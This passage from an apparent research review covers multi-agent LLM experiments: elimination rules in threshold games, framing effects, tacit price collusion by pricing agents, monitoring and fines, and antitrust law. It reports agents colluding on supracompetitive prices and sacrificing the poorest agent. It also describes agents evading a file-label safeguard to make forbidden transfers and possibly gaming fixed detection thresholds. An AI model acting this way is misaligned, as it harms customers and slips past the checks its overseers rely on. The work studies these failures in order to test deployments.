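| Poorest-out | A | 11 | Yes |
| Richest-out | C | 6 | No |

Of the four rules that eliminate someone early, only poorest-out guarantees that the survivors can still succeed, which makes the sacrifice tempting. In the games with GPT-4.1 Mini, the survivors could still cover the shortfall 96% of the time under poorest-out and 33% of the time under richest-out.

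### Results for seven models

The table gives mean fatality, the average percentage of the three agents that did not survive.

| Model | All-or-nothing | Random | Vote | Poorest-out | Richest-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41 | 16 | 18 | 48 | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 40 | 76 | 71 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 15 | 32 | 34 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0 | 9 | 8 | 15 | 22 |
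| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 18 | 35 | 19 | 42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 21 | 47 | 46 | 58 |

Changing the rule shifted fatality by 22 points (GPT-4.1 Nano) to 58 points (Claude Haiku 4.5), depending on the model. All-or-nothing was the safest rule for six of the seven models. For Gemini 3 Pro, richest-out was the safest and all-or-nothing was nearly the worst. The least safe rule was poorest-out for the two Gemini models, the vote for GPT-5.1, and richest-out for the other four.

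The reasoning traces suggest why some of these failures happened. Under the vote, GPT-5.1's agents kept their units to bargain with, and in failing games they contributed only 5% of the target in the first round. Under the random rule, GPT-5.1's agents noted in about half of their first-round traces from failing games that contributing would not reduce their own risk. Under richest-out, GPT-4.1 Mini's agents failed because many of them focused on not being the richest at the end of the round.

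Poorest-out was not the single safest rule in any of the 228 contexts for any model, although it tied with other rules in some, including easy contexts where no rule caused a failure. That is a good reason not to choose it by default, but it does not make richest-out a safe replacement. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, shifting the loss from the poorest agent to the richest would more than double fatality. An operator who made the switch to protect small firms could end up with more failures overall.

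Chen also reports that under poorest-out, the least-resourced agent was eliminated in 30% to 87% of games, depending on the model, and calls this targeting universal. But the rule eliminates the poorest agent whenever a round fails, so free-riding or bad arithmetic would raise the figure just as much as a plan to sacrifice somebody.

Some agents clearly had such a plan. In a game with resources of 0, 2 and 10 and a target of 12, one agent reasoned that paying nothing would keep A "the strictly poorest participant". It planned to then pay 12 units in the third round and survive as the only winner. No agent in that game had more than 10 units, so the plan could not have worked.

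### The reference player

Chen also compares the models with a simulated reference player. For each rule, this player chooses the equilibrium with the most survivors, preferring one without a needless sacrifice, and then makes random errors 10% of the time. Chen presents it as a norm for safe play, not as a prediction of what rational agents would do. All seven models did worse than the reference player under poorest-out and better under the random rule and all-or-nothing.

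These gaps are hard to compare between rules because the reference loses 4% of agents under poorest-out and 79% under the random rule. GPT-4.1 Mini lost similar shares under the two rules, 16% and 13%, yet it scores as 12 points less safe than the reference under poorest-out and 65 points safer under the random rule. The raw fatality figures are a better guide to what would happen to the agents.

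### Removing the loser's name

Chen separated the rule's wording from its consequence by deleting the part of the prompt that named the poorest or richest agent as the loser, while the software still applied the same rule. The test used GPT-5.1 in 17 contexts, including the 1, 5 and 6 case, with four games for each combination.

| Version of the prompt | Rounds | Games in which the poorest agent went out under poorest-out | Fatality under poorest-out minus richest-out (points) |
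|---|---|---|---|
| Loser named | 1 | 81% | +18 |
| Name removed | 1 | 22% | 0 |
| Loser named | 3 | 87% | +41 |
| Name removed | 3 | 65% | −5 |
| Neutral wording, loser named | 3 | 84% | +36 |
| Cooperative goal, loser named | 3 | 68% | +28 |
| Survival-only goal, loser named | 3 | 78% | +57 |

In one-round games, removing the name cut elimination of the poorest agent from 81% to 22%. Average payments rose from 29% to 129% of the group's target.

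Fatality under poorest-out fell by only 13 points. If a failed one-round game eliminates one agent out of three, that means about 39 points fewer failed games. The other 20 points of the drop would then be games that still failed but eliminated a different agent, perhaps one that had paid so much that it became the poorest.

Neutral wording and different goals changed the size of the effect for GPT-5.1, but poorest-out remained deadlier than richest-out in each version. This result holds only for GPT-5.1. Four of the other models lost more agents under richest-out even with the standard prompt.

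### Did the name add emphasis or knowledge?

Chen concludes that the named agent's prominence, not "payoff arithmetic", drives the targeting. The experiment does not establish this, because the two prompts led to the same payoffs but gave the agents different knowledge of them.

In the 1, 5 and 6 case with a single round, if the prompt names the poorest agent as the loser, B and C know that they will survive without paying. Paying only costs them units, so paying nothing is their dominant action. If the prompt does not name the loser, B and C can't rule out losing, and paying to avoid that risk can be sensible. An agent that cared only about surviving and keeping its units, and was unaffected by framing, could therefore behave exactly as GPT-5.1 did.

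The neutral version removed the dramatic labels but kept the fact about who loses, and the poorest agent went out almost as often as before (84% against 87%). This suggests that most of the effect came from the fact and little from the style of the sentence. A direct test of prominence would present the same fact less conspicuously, for example as one row of a payoff table.

Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, comes closer to testing prominence alone. Four agents requested shares of 100 units of computing capacity, and the software cut any request above 30 down to 30. Only some prompts disclosed this limit. An agent that needs fewer than 30 units has little reason to request exactly 30 after learning of the limit, but disclosure raised the number of such requests from 0 to 7 out of 256 among agents told to serve themselves, and from 2 to 16 out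 of 256 among agents told to maximise total welfare. A short instruction to request only what the task needs brought both counts to zero. The number did attract some agents, but the effect was far smaller than the one Chen found by deleting words that told agents whether they were in danger.

Identifying the loser in advance can also protect the group. Suppose the resources are 1, 1 and 10, the target is 8, and the richest-out rule applies. If the richest agent is told that a failed round will eliminate it, its safest move is to contribute all 8 units itself, and everyone survives. Without that information, it has no special reason to cover the target. In the three-round games, removing the loser's identity lowered fatality by 17 points under poorest-out but raised it by 29 under richest-out. An operator who hides who will bear a loss can therefore expect the effect to depend on which rule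 is hidden.

### What is left after several rounds

In three-round games, the poorest agent was eliminated 65% of the time, even though the prompt did not say who would lose. Chen attributes this to agents working out the rule from what happened. After a first elimination, agents inferred who the rule targeted in 85 of 131 reasoning traces, and at least one agent did so in 43 of 44 games. If so, as long as agents can see who is eliminated, leaving the target out of the prompt only delays the targeting.

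This can only be part of the explanation, because most of the 65% arose in the first round, when there was no elimination to learn from. Chen also points out that agents lose little by waiting when more rounds follow. This fits the first-round failures better, because an agent that holds back can still pay later, which is impossible in a one-round game.

The jump from 22% to 65% therefore mixes the effect of learning with that of a longer game. Comparing the two three-round versions isolates the effect of the name, which raised the figure from 65% to 87%. The true difference could be anywhere from 6 to 41 points.

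Other evidence on how long a framing's effect lasts is limited. Margolin (2026), in *A Push Down the Mountain*, an unfinished manuscript, put Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, in the role of a bank's trading agent. Another bank asked it six times to trade in a given direction, and described the result either as avoiding a loss or as making a gain. The agent complied with the first request 75% of the time under the loss wordings and 45% under the gain wordings, and with the second 80% and 40% of the time. The extra effect of the loss wordings shrank by 6.3 points with each later request.

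The framing may have worn off, but Margolin warns that every agent received the requests in the same order, so the later ones may simply have been harder to accept. Compliance also nearly stopped after the second request, which left little room for a gap between the loss and gain wordings. Of the 35 times an agent complied under the loss wordings, 31 were at the first two requests, as were all 17 under the gain wordings. How long a framing effect lasts also seems to vary by model. In *SODE* (2026), a framing that stressed the long horizon clearly raised cooperation and delayed its breakdown in Qwen, but the effect was weaker and less consistent in Llama.

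### How far the benchmark carries

Chen deliberately keeps the game simple so that any change in behaviour can only come from the rule, but as a result it resembles few deployments. The agents cannot talk, so they can neither promise to pay nor threaten anyone who doesn't. Elimination is permanent, whereas a firm that loses budget this month can still order next month. Chen also prompts agents to become the richest, which encourages rivalry. Replacing that goal with a cooperative one reduced elimination of the poorest agent from 87% to 68% in the wording test, but Chen did not try this on the other six models.

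Chen chose GPT-5.1 for the wording test because it had the highest fatality under poorest-out, so the name may well have a smaller effect on other models. The study also has a single author, and several of its seven models are small or old. Chen proposes reusing the procedure as the basis for certifying a rule in a particular deployment, and does not claim that the numbers will transfer.

### Changing the stakes and keeping the words

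The opposite experiment changes the consequence and keeps the rest of the prompt the same. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) does this with newer models in a similar threshold game. Six copies of a model each start with 40 units and pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool misses 120 units, everyone loses their remaining savings with probability p. Paying a fair share costs each copy 20 units and leaves it with 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average. The group should therefore pay nothing when p is below one half and meet the target when p is above it.

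Four of the five models (Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) paid about a fair share at every positive level of risk, while Grok 4.20 did not. A very cautious agent might pay a fair share because it could lose everything if the target is missed. At p = 0 there is nothing to lose, so caution cannot explain payments there, yet every model except GPT-5.6 Luna still paid about as much as before.

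Changing the wording had more effect, but only some changes mattered. Replacing "climate account" and "disaster" in the original prompt with plain terms made little difference. A sentence saying that only the agent's own final cash payoff mattered cut zero-risk payments from 20.9 to 0.3 units for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 20.0 to 1.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but Grok 4.20 still paid more than 36. At positive risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still each paid as much at p = 0.1 as at p = 0.9.

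The two games change different things, so this result need not conflict with Chen's finding that the rule matters a great deal. Huynh and colleagues varied how likely a shared loss was, which leaves an equal split as the obvious choice at every level of risk. Most of Chen's rules make one agent bear the loss, so the agents no longer have the same interests. Claude Haiku 4.5 took part in both studies, and a habit of paying its share would fit both its flat payments across risk levels in Huynh's game and the absence of deaths under Chen's all-or-nothing rule. That habit evidently broke down in Chen's game when a rule singled out one agent, and fatality rose to 46% when that agent was the poorest and 58% when it was the richest.

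When asked separately, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy had the higher expected payoff, and they changed their answers as the risk changed. A failure to understand the stakes therefore does not fully explain why their payments in the game hardly changed. An operator who asks agents about a penalty to check that they understand it may learn little about whether the penalty will change what they do.

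## Pricing agents: when steering produces or prevents collusion

In most of the experiments so far, the deployer wanted the agents to cooperate. But when agents set prices for competing sellers, cooperation can harm customers by making them pay more.

Suppose two suppliers sell the same sensor, and each has an agent that sets its price every day at $7 or $8. A sensor costs $4 to make. A hundred buyers a day will pay $7, but only 90 will pay $8. They go to the cheaper supplier and divide equally when the prices match. The suppliers' daily profits in dollars are:

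| | B charges $8 | B charges $7 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges $8** | A 180, B 180 | A 0, B 300 |
| **A charges $7** | A 300, B 0 | A 150, B 150 |

The suppliers face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means charging $8. If they trade only once, both charge $7. Economists call a price above this one-off equilibrium supracompetitive. If they trade every day, an agent that undercuts the $8 price gains $120 on the first day but loses $30 on every later day if the other agent responds by charging $7 from then on. Holding the price at $8 therefore pays if trading will continue for at least four more days on average. Sellers who keep prices up for this reason, without discussing it, are colluding tacitly.

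The two suppliers together gain $60 a day compared with what they would earn at a price of $7. The 90 remaining buyers together pay $90 a day more, and ten others go without a sensor. Cooperation has raised the agents' combined payoff but lowered the total for everyone affected.

A prosocial weight that counts only the suppliers' profits makes collusion easier to sustain, because a weight above 2 keeps the $8 price stable even in a single day's trading. If the weight also covers buyers' gains and losses, undercutting is better at any weight. Making agents "more cooperative" is therefore not a safety goal until somebody specifies whom they should cooperate with and at whose expense. The same ambiguity appears in the traveller's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, where contracts moved the two sellers 71% of the way from the lowest price to the highest. This counted as a success in the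 experiment but would be price-fixing in a market.

### Two sellers told to maximise profit

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, revised August 2026) found that pricing agents can set high prices without being asked to. Two agents, each working for a different firm, set prices for 300 periods. A firm that charges p sells 100x/(1 + x + y) units, where x = e^(8 − 4p) and y is the same expression for the rival's price. A lower price therefore wins some of the rival's customers but not all. Each unit costs 1 to make.

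In the one-off equilibrium, both firms charge 1.47 and earn 22.3 each per period. A monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92 and earn 33.8 from each. Each firm has a strong incentive to undercut the monopoly price. By the demand formula, a firm that cut its price to 1.65 would earn about 41 per period for as long as its rival stayed at 1.92, and the rival would earn about 20.

The agents did not know this formula. Each agent saw its unit cost, a price ceiling, the plans and insights it had written in the previous period, and up to 100 periods of both firms' prices and its own sales and profits. The agents could not send messages, and the prompt did not reveal that the competitor was an AI. The main experiments used the 0613 version of GPT-4, the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it had no competitor.

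Both versions of the prompt made long-run profit the top priority. The first, the profit wording, repeated that goal and told the agent not to take actions that "undermine profitability". The second, the undercutting wording, encouraged "risky or aggressive" experiments and reminded the agent that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars.

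| Wording and model | Runs | Average price | Average profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off equilibrium | | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| Undercutting wording, GPT-4 | 21 | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| Undercutting wording, earlier profit preferred, GPT-4 | 12 | 1.69 | 28.3 |
| Profit wording, GPT-4 | 21 | Higher, in some runs above 1.92 | Close to monopoly level |
| Profit wording, GPT-5.2 | 21 | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Monopoly | | 1.92 | 33.8 |

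Prices were supracompetitive under both wordings, and clearly higher under the profit wording. The reminder about undercutting gave the agents no new fact. The researchers asked 20 fresh agents with each wording whether pricing below the competitor would typically sell more, and all of them said yes. The difference is therefore closer to pure framing than most in this field. However, the two texts also differ in how much risk they encourage, so the experiment can't attribute the effect to any one phrase.

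The third row of results comes from a test of a remedy from economic theory. Sellers who care less about the future have less reason to fear retaliation, so Fish and colleagues told the agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. Prices did not change, and the agents mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often in their plans. They suggest that any mention of the future may make the model think about it more. But the instruction gave no discount rate, and an agent that discounted later profit only slightly would have had almost as much reason to keep prices high.

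When the two firms used different wordings, the firm with the undercutting wording charged less and earned more than its rival. Customers were also better off than when both agents had the profit wording, because an agent with the profit wording charged less when its rival undercut it. The high prices persisted when demand changed randomly and when the two products differed in quality.

The researchers compared the wordings only on GPT-4, a model from 2023. In February 2026 they reran just the profit wording, on GPT-5.2 with a high reasoning setting. Prices and profits ended about halfway between equilibrium and monopoly levels. Better reasoning did not remove supracompetitive pricing, but it is unknown whether a reminder about undercutting would still lower prices.

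### The same effect in an auction

In an auction, collusion harms the seller rather than buyers, because colluding bidders keep the price down. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same amount, v, to both. The higher bidder won and paid its own bid. If the auction were held only once, both would bid v in equilibrium and neither would make a profit.

When reminded that lower bids mean lower payments, agents often bid well below the item's value, v, and earned 0.115v each per auction. When reminded that higher bids win more often, they bid close to v and earned 0.006v. Since the bidders' combined profit comes out of the seller's revenue, the seller received about 77% of the item's value in the first case and 99% in the second. Both reminders are true, and a conscientious deployer could write either. The experiment, from March 2024, had 12 runs for each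 wording.

### Do the agents fear a price war?

If the agents keep prices up because they expect retaliation, their written plans might show it. The plans from the main experiment contain 88,419 sentences, and 239 of them mention a price war. Of those, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than starting one, and about 60% of them came from agents with the profit wording.

An agent's written reasons may not influence the price it sets, so Fish and colleagues tested this by changing the plans. They rewound finished runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, deleted its saved insights and let it choose a new price. Across 3,024 trials, the price was 0.039 higher on average than in the original run. Sentences about undercutting, inserted in the same way, lowered it by 0.038. Deleting the insights can't explain both a rise and a fall, so the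 agents acted on what the plans contained.

But the effect is small compared with a monopoly markup of 0.92. It was larger with the undercutting wording (0.058) than with the profit wording (0.020), perhaps because agents with the profit wording were already avoiding price cuts. The test measured only the next price, so it does not show how much of the difference after 300 periods comes from agents anticipating retaliation.

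The agents actually retaliated only mildly. When a rival cut its price by 10 cents, an agent given the profit wording cut its own by about 1 cent in the next period, and one given the undercutting wording by about a fifth of a cent. These are averages from a regression that explains only a small part of the variation in prices. The cuts are in the direction expected of punishment, but they are too small to deter a seller that knew how its rival would react, so the agents may have been avoiding a price war that their rivals would never have started.

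### Markets with different models

Competing sellers may buy their agents from different companies. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in a market with the same kind of demand and gave them a shortened version of the profit wording. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek Flash, each its provider's cheapest, with reasoning off or at the minimum. Lee ran each of 11 model combinations 20 times, for 200 periods per run.

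The equilibrium price with four sellers is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. In the table, the collusion index is 0 if average profit is at the equilibrium level and 100 if it is at the monopoly level. The consumer index is 0 if consumers get what they would under monopoly and 100 if they get what they would in equilibrium. A run counts as stable if prices had almost stopped changing by the last 50 periods.

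| Models in the market | Collusion index | Average price | Consumer index | Stable runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79 | 1.91 | 21 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72 | 2.29 | −19 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24 | 1.51 | 76 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15 | 2.62 | −11 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92 | 2.08 | −1 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73 | 1.82 | 32 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35 | 2.06 | 15 | 1 |
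| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33 | 1.56 | 69 | 16 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −4 | 1.55 | 85 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −11 | 1.55 | 91 | 2 |
| One of each | 2 | 1.41 | 94 | 5 |

The GPT-only market shows why profit alone is a poor measure of collusion. In 14 of the 20 runs, prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying, which made the market's index negative. Consumers were worse off than under a monopoly, although the sellers earned less than in equilibrium.

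Mixing models had no consistent effect. The average index was 31 in mixed markets and 40 in single-model markets, a difference that could be due to chance. Pairing Gemini with Claude or DeepSeek gave a higher index than the average of the two models' single-model markets, while pairing Claude with DeepSeek or GPT gave a lower one. Lee attributes this to the sellers' opening prices. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50, and both lowered their prices for about 30 periods and then mostly stopped. Prices therefore tended to settle higher in a market with two Gemini sellers.

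This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for individual pairs is weak. None of the seven mixing effects remained significant in Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons. The lower index in the market with one of each did pass a second test and appeared in both batches of runs, but the effect for Gemini and GPT changed sign between batches.

After period 30, Gemini sellers newly undercut by a rival lowered their own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18% of the time. Economists dispute whether older pricing algorithms coordinate on high prices or merely stop trying other prices too early. Lee's figures suggest that these two models kept prices high largely by leaving them unchanged, though both had reacted to about half of new undercuts in the first 30 periods.

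### Who gets the money

The sellers that raised prices profited less from the increase than some of their rivals did. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini's price ended at an average of 1.85 and DeepSeek's at 1.79. That six-cent difference shifted profit worth 28 index points from Gemini to DeepSeek, and Gemini seldom responded. Across all six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and each of the three more than GPT.

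Lee reports the same order in the market with one of each model, but in the figures for that market, Claude is slightly ahead of DeepSeek (16 against 12). The general pattern also occurs in human markets, where a firm that leads on price can lose sales to followers who charge a little less. Lee expects the ranking of models to be outdated within months. The ranking also comes from one prompt and from models that could hardly reason before answering, so a firm shouldn't choose a pricing model based on it.

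For a competition authority, these results are useful mainly as a warning that variety among vendors does not guarantee competitive prices, and that removing one model from a market could raise or lower them.

### A ban in the prompt and a fine in the software

If a profit instruction can produce collusion, a deployer might try instructing agents not to collude. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared such an instruction with enforced sanctions in Cournot markets, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms sell two products, and each firm makes one of them more cheaply than its rival. They can collude by dividing the market, with each firm producing only the product it makes more cheaply.

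In the 2024 experiment by Lin and others on which they built, firms could earn more by dividing the market than by competing. The price of each product was 100 − Q/2, where Q is its total output. A unit cost a firm 40 for its better product and 50 for the other. In equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of its better product and 27 of the other, the price is 63.3, and each firm earns 1,444 a round. If they divide the market, each makes 60 units of only its better product, the price rises to 70, and each earns 1,800.

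The new experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three same-model and three mixed pairs. In the ungoverned condition, the agents maximised profit. In the second, their prompts also contained a written ban on collusion and market division. In the third, software monitored outputs and applied a public set of rules. Penalties began with warnings, then rose to fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and then to suspension from the market. Firms could return to good standing, and each round they received a notice of their status and how to improve it.

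The researchers rated each run from tier 0 (no evidence of collusion) to tier 4 (severe collusion). The rating depends on how far two measures exceed their equilibrium values: how much each product's output is concentrated in one firm, and how much each firm specialises in one product. Complete division of the market in Lin's example would be tier 4.

| Outcome over 90 runs | Ungoverned | Written ban | Enforced rules |
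|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The average tier fell under enforced rules in all six pairs. The written ban had mixed effects that don't show in the average across pairs. It lowered the average tier for two Grok agents from 3.20 to 2.40 and raised it for two GPT-5 Mini agents from 2.93 to 3.60. A deployer who added the ban as a precaution could have made matters worse, though some of the variation may be noise, since each pair had 15 runs per condition.

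These results are good evidence that a general ban in the prompt is an unreliable safeguard against collusion. They are weaker evidence that the fines themselves reduced collusion, since the notices also changed what the agents read. A fourth condition with the same notices but no fines would isolate the effect of the fines. The threat of fines also did not prevent all violations, since the software issued 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs.

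### What the detector can miss

As with the stockpiling fine, deterrence depends on detection. Detection is especially hard here because lawful and collusive conduct can look alike. For example, a firm might specialise in one product simply because it makes the other badly.

The monitoring software measured concentration and specialisation, which also determine the tier. It also checked for firms that changed output in step or whose outputs stayed unusually similar. The experiment therefore shows that agents reduced the signs for which the software could fine them, but it does not show that they competed.

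Using Lin's numbers, suppose each firm makes 35 units of its better product and 25 of the other. Total output of each product is 60, so the price is 70, the same as when they divided the market. Each firm earns 1,550, more than in equilibrium. But output is less concentrated and the firms are less specialised than in equilibrium, so the run would be in tier 0. The additional checks for similar outputs might catch this, depending on their thresholds, but the outcome score would not.

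Nothing in the results suggests that the agents found this strategy, but the fall in profit can't rule it out, because the fines reduced profits too. Prices or consumer surplus would be a better test. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. An authority in a real market would also have to estimate the firms' costs before it could calculate a competitive benchmark.

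### The missing agreement

Competition law has trouble with collusion between pricing agents because it usually requires coordination between firms. California's Cartwright Act and Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal law against cartels, both prohibit agreements that restrain trade, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*. EU and UK law also cover concerted practices, which involve coordination but can fall short of an agreement. Two merchants who each write "maximise long-run profit" in a private prompt have not obviously agreed or coordinated, even if their agents reach a monopoly price.

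Merchants may not know that their pricing agents are colluding. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, and it answered that it would not, although GPT-4 agents had already reached supracompetitive prices in their experiment. Their paper quotes the economist Timo Klein, who warned in 2020 that such cases may be very hard to prosecute because a business may be unaware of the strategy its algorithm has learned.

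Enforcers have shown little sympathy for companies that blame the model for its pricing. Daniel Glad, a senior official for criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Department of Justice, said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He meant that a company needs to understand its own pricing technology. This standard applies to compliance programmes and does not make it a crime for two agents to set prices independently.

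### California: a shared algorithm, but still a conspiracy

California's *AB 325*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a contract, combination or conspiracy to restrain trade. Cleary Gottlieb explains that an algorithm is common if it has two or more users and uses competitors' data to set prices or commercial terms. Morgan Lewis' *California’s Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) describes a second new basis for liability, coercing others to adopt the prices that such an algorithm recommends.

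Two merchants who use the same commercial language model and feed it each other's prices might have a common pricing algorithm under California's new law. But the law still requires a conspiracy or coercion, and nobody conspired with or coerced anyone in the experiment by Fish and colleagues. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* argues that the law may add little to the range of existing violations because of this requirement.

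An earlier, broader draft would have banned using a common pricing algorithm if the user knew, or should have known, that somebody else would use it for similar products, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Bloomberg Government's *Algorithmic Pricing Restrictions Pass California Legislature* (2025) reports that the bill's author narrowed it before passage to avoid affecting ordinary business practices. The concern was reasonable, given how many businesses might use the same few models.

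The change most likely to matter for independent agents is procedural. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a complaint under the Cartwright Act now has to make a conspiracy plausible, but it does not have to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. When separate agents set matching prices, independent action would be very difficult to exclude. The new rule makes it easier for such a case to reach the stage where a court examines the evidence, but the claimant still has to prove a conspiracy. Morgan Lewis considers it an open question whether federal courts will apply the rule.

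### New York: rents and reckless disregard

New York's law covers only residential rents, but it depends less on proof of a traditional agreement. According to the New York State Senate's summary, it forbids anyone to help landlords, knowingly or with reckless disregard, agree not to compete, including by operating or licensing software that performs a "coordinating function" among them. Bloomberg Government's *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law* (2025) reports that the law took effect on 15 December 2025 and that the property software company RealPage has challenged it in court.

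Landlords can be liable too. *Algorithmic Pricing* (Rosen, 2025) quotes a clause that treats setting rents in certain ways, knowingly or with reckless disregard, as an unlawful agreement in itself. A memo from the law firm Paul, Weiss, *New York Restricts Use of Algorithms in Setting Residential Rents*, identifies these ways as the use of coordinating algorithms. A claimant therefore has less need to show that landlords talked to each other, but does need to show that a tool coordinated them. Two landlords whose separate agents each read public listings may not be using such a tool.

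Both statutes work best against a service that collects data from competitors and recommends prices to all of them. They are poorly suited to cases where each seller runs its own agent, and even less suited to cases where the sellers use different models. In the Cournot experiment without governance, pairs of different models had average tiers between 2.93 and 3.60, about as high as same-model pairs.

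Lee raises a further difficulty for laws that assign blame by conduct. A court that looked for the firm whose agent led prices up would find the one that gained least among the three collusive models, while the firm that gained most had an agent that only followed, pricing a little below the leader.

Evidence of coordination would be easier to find if the agents could talk to each other. Fish and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs in which models that had other ways to communicate used them to collude. Agents that can't talk can still leave a record in their notes. In Lee's markets, words such as "collude" or "collusion" appeared in the notes of Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in 21% to 34% of periods, but almost never appeared in GPT's. A claimant would certainly want to read such notes, but they only record what a model wrote about the market, and the sellers may never have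 seen them.

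## Testing the configuration that will be deployed

A firm's pricing agent will run on the firm's own prompt, against rivals the firm did not choose, and under the rules of its particular marketplace. A model ranking like Lee's helps only if it still holds under those conditions, and the experiments described so far suggest that it often won't.

Models, payoffs, framings, personas and rules all change what a group of agents does, and the effect of one often depends on the others. Shifting the loss from the poorest agent to the richest, for instance, saved agents running on Gemini 3 Pro but eliminated more of those running on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Because such effects don't simply add up, a deployer can't measure each one separately or rely on a score for the model alone to predict how a deployment will behave, and has to test the combination that will run.

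This argument is weakest where software makes the decision instead of the model. A cap on order size applies to every model, so the deployer mainly has to test the code and check whether agents get around the cap by splitting orders.

Nobody can test every configuration, because any edit to a prompt creates a new one. Reid and colleagues even say that testing with new wording or a new tool means testing a different agent. But a deployer only needs to know how its own configuration behaves and whether close variants behave the same way. If ten paraphrases of the ordering prompt lead to the same orders, an eleventh probably will too. If the orders differ, the deployer knows not to trust a result from any single wording.

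### A protocol for the purchasing platform

The operator of the purchasing platform could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the configuration. Record the exact model versions, prompts, personas, payoffs, rules, tools and sampling settings, and decide before the first run which outcomes count as failures.
2. Make changes that should have no effect: multiply every payoff by the same positive number (the payoff scale), swap the order of the options, paraphrase the prompt.
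3. Make a change that should have a known effect, such as introducing a fine.
4. Change one rule at a time and keep everything else the same.
5. Run the mixtures of models that the platform will admit.
6. Report the results for each model and each mixture separately.
7. Test again after any change to the models, prompts, payoffs, rules or tools.

The reason for the second step is clearest for payoff scale. As *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* points out, multiplying all payoffs by the same factor should not change a rational agent's behavior, so any change reveals something about the model. On a real platform, though, every amount has to be scaled, because if fines grow tenfold and the agents' budgets don't, the stakes really have changed.

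Agents trying to match each other can also have good reasons to respond to option order. In a Battle of the Sexes experiment in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), eleven of twelve model pairings settled mostly or entirely on the option the first player preferred. That option was also listed first, so the experiment could not show which feature led the agents to choose it. Swapping the order would help separate the two effects.

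A finding of "no effect" should also come with a margin of error. If agents cooperate in half of 390 runs under one wording and half of 390 under another, the margin of error on the difference is still about 7 percentage points either way. The operator should decide in advance how large a difference it can tolerate and do enough runs to rule out anything larger.

For the third step, the operator can compare a fine of 5 points with one of half a point, changing only the number in the announcement. Only the larger fine makes modest ordering the dominant strategy, so agents that respond to payoffs should stockpile much less under the larger fine and about as much as before under the smaller one. If both fines reduce stockpiling equally, raising the amount may achieve nothing.

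Abdullah X ran a check of this kind. A planning agent could pass a confidential file to a specialist in its own organisation or to one outside, but company policy forbade outside transfers without approval. The outside route was always worth 10 points. Cutting the value of the inside route from 10 points to 2 raised forbidden transfers from 0% to 20.8% of runs in the condition with no added rule or safeguard. The change was in the expected direction, but asking for approval was still worth 9 points, so an agent that compared every route stood to gain only 1 point from the forbidden one.

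The fourth step, changing one rule at a time, is Chen's method. It does not detect rules that are harmless separately but harmful together, so the final set of rules needs its own test.

The mix of models matters because agents often cooperate best with copies of themselves. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 16 models and found that most cooperated no more with other models than with copies of themselves. A single model can be enough to undermine cooperation in a market. In the Battle of the Sexes paper's separate prisoner's dilemma test, a model with 8 billion parameters defected, and every mixed pairing that included it ended in mutual defection, even though its larger partners had always cooperated with copies of themselves.

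Averages across models are a poor basis for choosing one. One of Abdullah X's safeguards checked only a file's current label, which an agent could change by converting the file. The safeguard let through 22 forbidden transfers in 384 runs (5.7%). DeepSeek V3.2 made 18 in its 96 runs (19%), Mistral Small 4 made four (4%), and two other models made none. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that even variants derived from related checkpoints (saved versions of a model) could produce systematically different group behaviour. This is a good reason to repeat the tests even after an update that the provider calls minor.

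### Counting attempts as well as failures

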